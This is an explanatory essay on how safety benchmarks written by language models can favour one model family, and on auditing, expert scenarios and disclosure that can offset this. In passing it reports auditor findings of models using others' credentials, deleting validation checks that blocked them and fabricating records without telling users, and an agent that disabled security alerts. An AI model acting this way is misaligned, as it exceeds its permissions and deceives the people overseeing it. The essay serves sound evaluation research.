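For a safety benchmark, testers would compare models from different families that have the same overall failure rate and look for prompts that one family fails more often. In a crossed test, they could count how many of each generator's prompts are unusually hard for its own family. If generator A writes far fewer such prompts than generators B and C, it has probably missed some of its family's weaknesses.

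Estimating overall ability from generator A's test alone would make family A look safer than it is, and prompts that are equally hard for every family would then seem unfairly hard for family A. Exam boards avoid this by estimating ability from anchor items, which work the same way in every group. A crossed test could use prompts from several generators as anchors, if testers can find enough that show no DIF.

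#### DIF in language models

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies the method to language models, but the groups it compares are languages. Across ten languages, an average of 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. On MMLU, the average was 31.8% across six languages, with a high of 69% for Swahili. Over both tests, the average shift in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for an item of medium difficulty. Large DIF can therefore occur even when the questions are supposed to be the same.

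Comparing single items measures differential item functioning (DIF) only if the comparison adjusts for the underlying trait. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares answers to questionnaire items in Chinese and English without this adjustment, and warns against reading the differences as conventional DIF. The same warning applies to a plain list of the prompts that family A fails more often than family B.

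In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,348 individual models on 5,761 items from BBH, a reasoning test, and showed that models with similar accuracy can succeed on different items. They also estimated how much of each model's score came from a tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers. A similar analysis of safety tests could estimate how much of a model family's score comes from a tendency to refuse.

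The closest check by model family is the one described earlier from *M-GATE*, which rescored models on items chosen without one family's panel member. Those items were easier for every model, so the researchers calculated

Δ = change in the family's score − average change in all other models' scores.

The effect was negligible for OpenAI and Google, but the paper still advises readers to allow for selection bias when interpreting the scores of panel models and their relatives.

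Developers can run the same check on generators. In the invented table, removing generator A's prompts raises family A's failure rate from 6.7% to 8.5%, while the rates for B and C each fall by 0.5 points. Family A's rate therefore rises by 2.3 points relative to the others.

A full DIF analysis by family would be harder. Exam boards often have hundreds of candidates in each group, but a model family may have only a dozen members, many of them closely related. Estimates for single prompts would be rough, and testers would probably have to pool the prompts in each category.

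### Categories that every generator omits

A crossed test, like capture-recapture, finds a category only if at least one generator writes about it. If family C failed 60% of the time in a category that none of the three generators proposed, the invented table would stay the same, and so would the differences from the predicted rates and the results of any DIF analysis.

Giving every generator the same seed makes their prompts comparable, but it can also cause the generators to leave out the same things. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* cites reviews that found most safety evaluations grade single responses to prompts written by researchers. Those with longer conversations often assume that the user is malicious. Harms that build up over many exchanges with an ordinary user can therefore go untested. Adding generators will not close this gap if the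 seed specifies single prompts.

Testers can repeat the crossed test with different seeds, including a very short one that leaves the format open. This should reveal omissions caused by the seed. To find situations that language models in general tend not to propose, testers need evidence from other sources.

### Searches, experts and real use

OpenAI combines fixed tests with agents that search for failures and observation of real use. The fixed tests are mostly based on failures OpenAI has already seen, so they are good for checking whether a known problem has returned in a new model. They are less suitable for comparing OpenAI's models with other families, because they are likely to concentrate on weaknesses that OpenAI's models have shown.

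#### Searching each target separately

An auditor agent can change the task and the environment after each attempt, so it can find weaknesses that no fixed prompt would expose. OpenAI reports that its auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

Each target ends up with a different test, which makes results harder to compare. RBC-Ukraine, a news agency that covered OpenAI's post, notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the failures happen in real use. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that fixed question-and-answer benchmarks are the only evaluations that researchers can easily compare numerically across laboratories and over time.

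OpenAI's partial solution is to turn gaps found by auditors into fixed tests. For a fair comparison between families, auditors would have to search every family equally hard. If they searched only family A, the new prompts would make A look worse than equally unsafe families, just as filtering prompts with one of A's models would.

#### Asking specialists

Experts can propose situations that all the generators miss and say what a good answer would be. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators' specialist knowledge helps them think of new ways to probe models. The work is slow, but people can do it on a fairly large scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's audit used about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, which an automated investigator then explored.

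Experts have blind spots too. A team of biologists, for example, may know little about children's medicine. Scenarios written by experts are most informative as another row in the crossed test, run on every model family and graded by the same judges. If one family does much worse on the experts' row than expected from its averages, the generators have probably missed something that matters for that family.

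#### Watching real use

Real use can reveal failures that nobody would have listed in advance. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering those too.

OpenAI describes several limits of observation. Monitors miss some failures, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. Different models have different users and tasks, so their failure rates are hard to compare. Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own researchers, whose work is unlike most people's.

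To make comparisons easier, OpenAI has different models continue de-identified conversations from the same point. When the task involves tools, another model simulates the results. The situations are real, but errors in the simulation can still reveal that the conversation is a test. If OpenAI's own model wrote the earlier replies, the set may also favour situations that this model tends to get into. A neutral comparison would need conversations that began with models from several families.

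These methods can support one another. A failure seen in real use can become a seed, several generators can write variations on it, and a crossed test can show which families share the weakness. However, NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, as warning that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested.

### Anthropic's advice on designing tests

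Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations on November 13, 2026. According to Business Standard, the company advises developers to start with a clearly defined question and involve subject experts such as psychologists and biologists. It also distinguishes observational tests, which examine how a model behaves, from causal tests, which examine whether a particular change affected that behaviour. By these definitions, the invented table is observational, and the experiments with rewording and realistic settings are causal.

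Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". A test that counts only refusals would miss that failure.

The company also recommends longer conversations in which one model plays the user and adapts to the target's answers. The target fails if it responds inappropriately at any point. These conversations cover gradual escalation, which a single prompt cannot, but they complicate a crossed test. Every family has to get the same number of turns, because a model that fails 2% of the time on each of ten independent turns fails 18% of conversations. The families also receive different messages after the first one. Testers therefore have to vary the model that plays the user separately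 from the generator that writes the scenario, since Bloom's experiments showed that the choice of user model can hide a failure.

Anthropic warns that a model acting as a judge may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from its own company. Ryan reports that its three priorities are to define what a test measures, check automated judges against people, and report statistical uncertainty. All three are sensible, but only the first helps much with coverage, because a clear definition makes it easier to notice what is missing.

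Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million research grant programme, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. It lists "circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or related models, as a common fault. It doesn't warn about a model writing the test for related models, but the same reasoning suggests using more than one generator.

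### What a benchmark report should disclose

In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, says that evaluators should ask whether a test covers all the relevant cases and then provide evidence that it does. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) puts a similar question about mathematics olympiad problems: do they capture all the components of reasoning, and only those? For a model-written safety benchmark, readers cannot begin to answer such questions without knowing how the developers made it. A report should include:

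- The generator: its exact version, its model family, and how many times it ran.
- The seed: the full instructions, examples and settings, along with any source texts.
- The filters: each rule and threshold, how many prompts it removed from each category, and how each family did on a sample of the rejected prompts.
- The reference models: every model whose answers influenced which prompts the developers wrote or kept, and how the scores change without each family's influence.
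- The judge: its version and rubric, and how often it agrees with human graders on each family's answers.
- Known omissions: the users, languages, settings and kinds of failure that the benchmark does not test, and the list of situations against which the developers measured coverage.

Some of this disclosure conflicts with keeping a test secret. If developers publish all the prompts, later models may train on them, and a detailed seed could help somebody produce close imitations. Developers can still publish the categories and the number of prompts in each, and let an outside evaluator inspect the rest.

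The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, which is about tests of dangerous capabilities, asks companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. When developers claim that model family A is safer than family B, they could say how badly A would have to do in an untested category to reverse the order.

A report on the hypothetical crossed test might state that generator A wrote no questions about children's medicine, that model family A failed 33% of the other generators' questions on that topic, and that no generator tested conversations of more than one turn.
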